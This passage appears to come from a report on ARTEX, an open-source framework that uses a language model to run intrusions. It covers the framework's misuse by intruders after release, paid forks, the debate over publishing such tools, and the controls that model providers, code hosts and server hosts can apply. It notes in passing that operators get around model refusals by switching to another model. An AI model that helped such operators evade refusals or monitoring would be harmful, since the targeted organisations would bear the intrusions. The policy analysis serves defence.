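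The FBI and Google both mention a paid edition called ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller. The developer could be selling it, since an author can usually offer the same code under a different license. Someone else could also be selling it, because the AGPL lets people charge for copies as long as they give buyers the source code. In that case, the developer's withdrawal may have helped the seller by removing a free competitor.

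ARTEX PRO, the paid edition, may be easier to investigate than the free copies because taking payments and delivering a product leaves records. Its seller could also refuse customers who can't show that they do authorized work, whereas people can copy a free fork without dealing with anyone. But a seller who doesn't care about misuse can improve the product and help customers use it, which could make intruders more capable.

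Independent copies of CyberStrikeAI similarly stayed online after ThreatBook withdrew it in late November. The company said it had permanently removed the platform from GitHub and similar sites, but by then the project had 7,400 stars and more than 1,300 forks.

With each withdrawal, new users lost the obvious place to get the tool, and existing users lost the original maintainer's updates. But these losses are small when somebody else takes over. One ARTEX fork advertises itself as a continuously maintained version of the original. ARTEX's withdrawal also didn't stop Vapor Panda from starting to use it nine days later.

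### The dispute over publishing such tools

Supporters of publication can point out that defenders need realistic tools to test their systems, and that many can't afford commercial ones. Public code also helps researchers investigate a tool, even if they never run it. ReversingLabs could compare builds of ARTEX, and researchers found its consoles by their shared icon. Both would have been harder if the tool had circulated only among criminals.

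The main argument on the other side is how quickly the tool was misused. Intruders were using ARTEX within about five weeks of its release, and had another five to ten weeks before the developer withdrew it. They could start the day they downloaded it, while the manufacturer with the supplier portal would have needed to hear about the tool, get permission to run it, test it safely and then fix what it found. Attackers are likely to benefit first even if defenders receive a tool on the same day.

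When security researchers find a single flaw, they customarily tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing. That doesn't work well for a framework, because there is no single maker to tell. ARTEX exploits old passwords, excessive permissions and forgotten servers at thousands of organizations, and no patch can fix them all.

A developer could still release a framework in stages. Verified testers might get it first, and the public version might come some months later or leave out the parts that keep control of a machine after a break-in. ThreatBook, for example, has a closed edition for verified companies. But somebody has to decide who counts as a legitimate tester, and an independent researcher or a small charity may not qualify. Criminals may also get copies anyway, as they did with Cobalt Strike.

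The benefit of a delay would depend on how much intruders need a finished framework, and the evidence on that is mixed. The attacker in Google's six-hour case managed with a coding chatbot and prepared instructions, while the espionage group that tried to build a framework with Gemini failed. Better models will probably make such tools easier to build, which weakens the case for keeping finished ones private.

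Delaying a tool's release still looks more useful than withdrawing it afterward, because a delay gives defenders time while the developer still controls every copy. But the extra months help only if defenders use them to fix their systems.

### What model providers and code hosts can do

ARTEX, Cairn and similar frameworks need a language model, so the companies that run models have some control over their use. These companies can train models to refuse, monitor accounts for signs of an attack, and verify customers' identities before allowing security work. Google relied on monitoring when it cut off the assets of the group that was building a framework with Gemini. Refusals may only delay an operator who can switch to another model, as one operator in Check Point's sample did.

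Identity checks would help honest testers, because a provider could give them access that it denies to unverified users. The checks would help less against intruders who use stolen accounts. But if a long-standing customer's account suddenly starts running hundreds of agents at night, the provider could still pause it and call the customer, which might spare them the kind of charges that some victims have faced.

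Companies have less control over models that people can download. Once someone has a model on their own computer, its maker can't see what they do with it or take it back, much as Autumn-27 can't recall ARTEX. A customer refused by DeepSeek could also rent the same model from another hosting company. But running a large model privately requires expensive hardware, and intruders chose DeepSeek's Flash models partly for their low price. Refusals by the cheapest hosts would therefore raise costs for some attackers, even if they stopped few completely.

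Code hosts such as GitHub could remove the forks. The author can't easily demand removal on copyright grounds, because the license permits copying, so a host would have to act under its own abuse rules. The FBI notes that copies also exist on other code-sharing platforms, and anyone with the files can upload them again under a new name.

Removal could still discourage casual users. ARTEX installations rose after the English translation appeared, which suggests that convenience affects how many people try the tool, though news coverage may explain part of the rise. Thousands of forks come from that translation, so a host could make the most convenient copies harder to get with fairly few decisions. Removal would also inconvenience the students, testers and researchers who use the same copies, and would do almost nothing to stop a group like Vapor Panda, which needed to find the program only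 once.

Companies that rent out servers may be better able to detect misuse than GitHub, which can see that someone copied ARTEX but not whom they attack with it. A hosting company can see that one of its servers is sending thousands of login attempts to banks, and can disconnect that server without judging whether the program should be public. But an authorized test may look the same from outside, so the company would have to ask the customer for proof of permission and check it with the target's owner.
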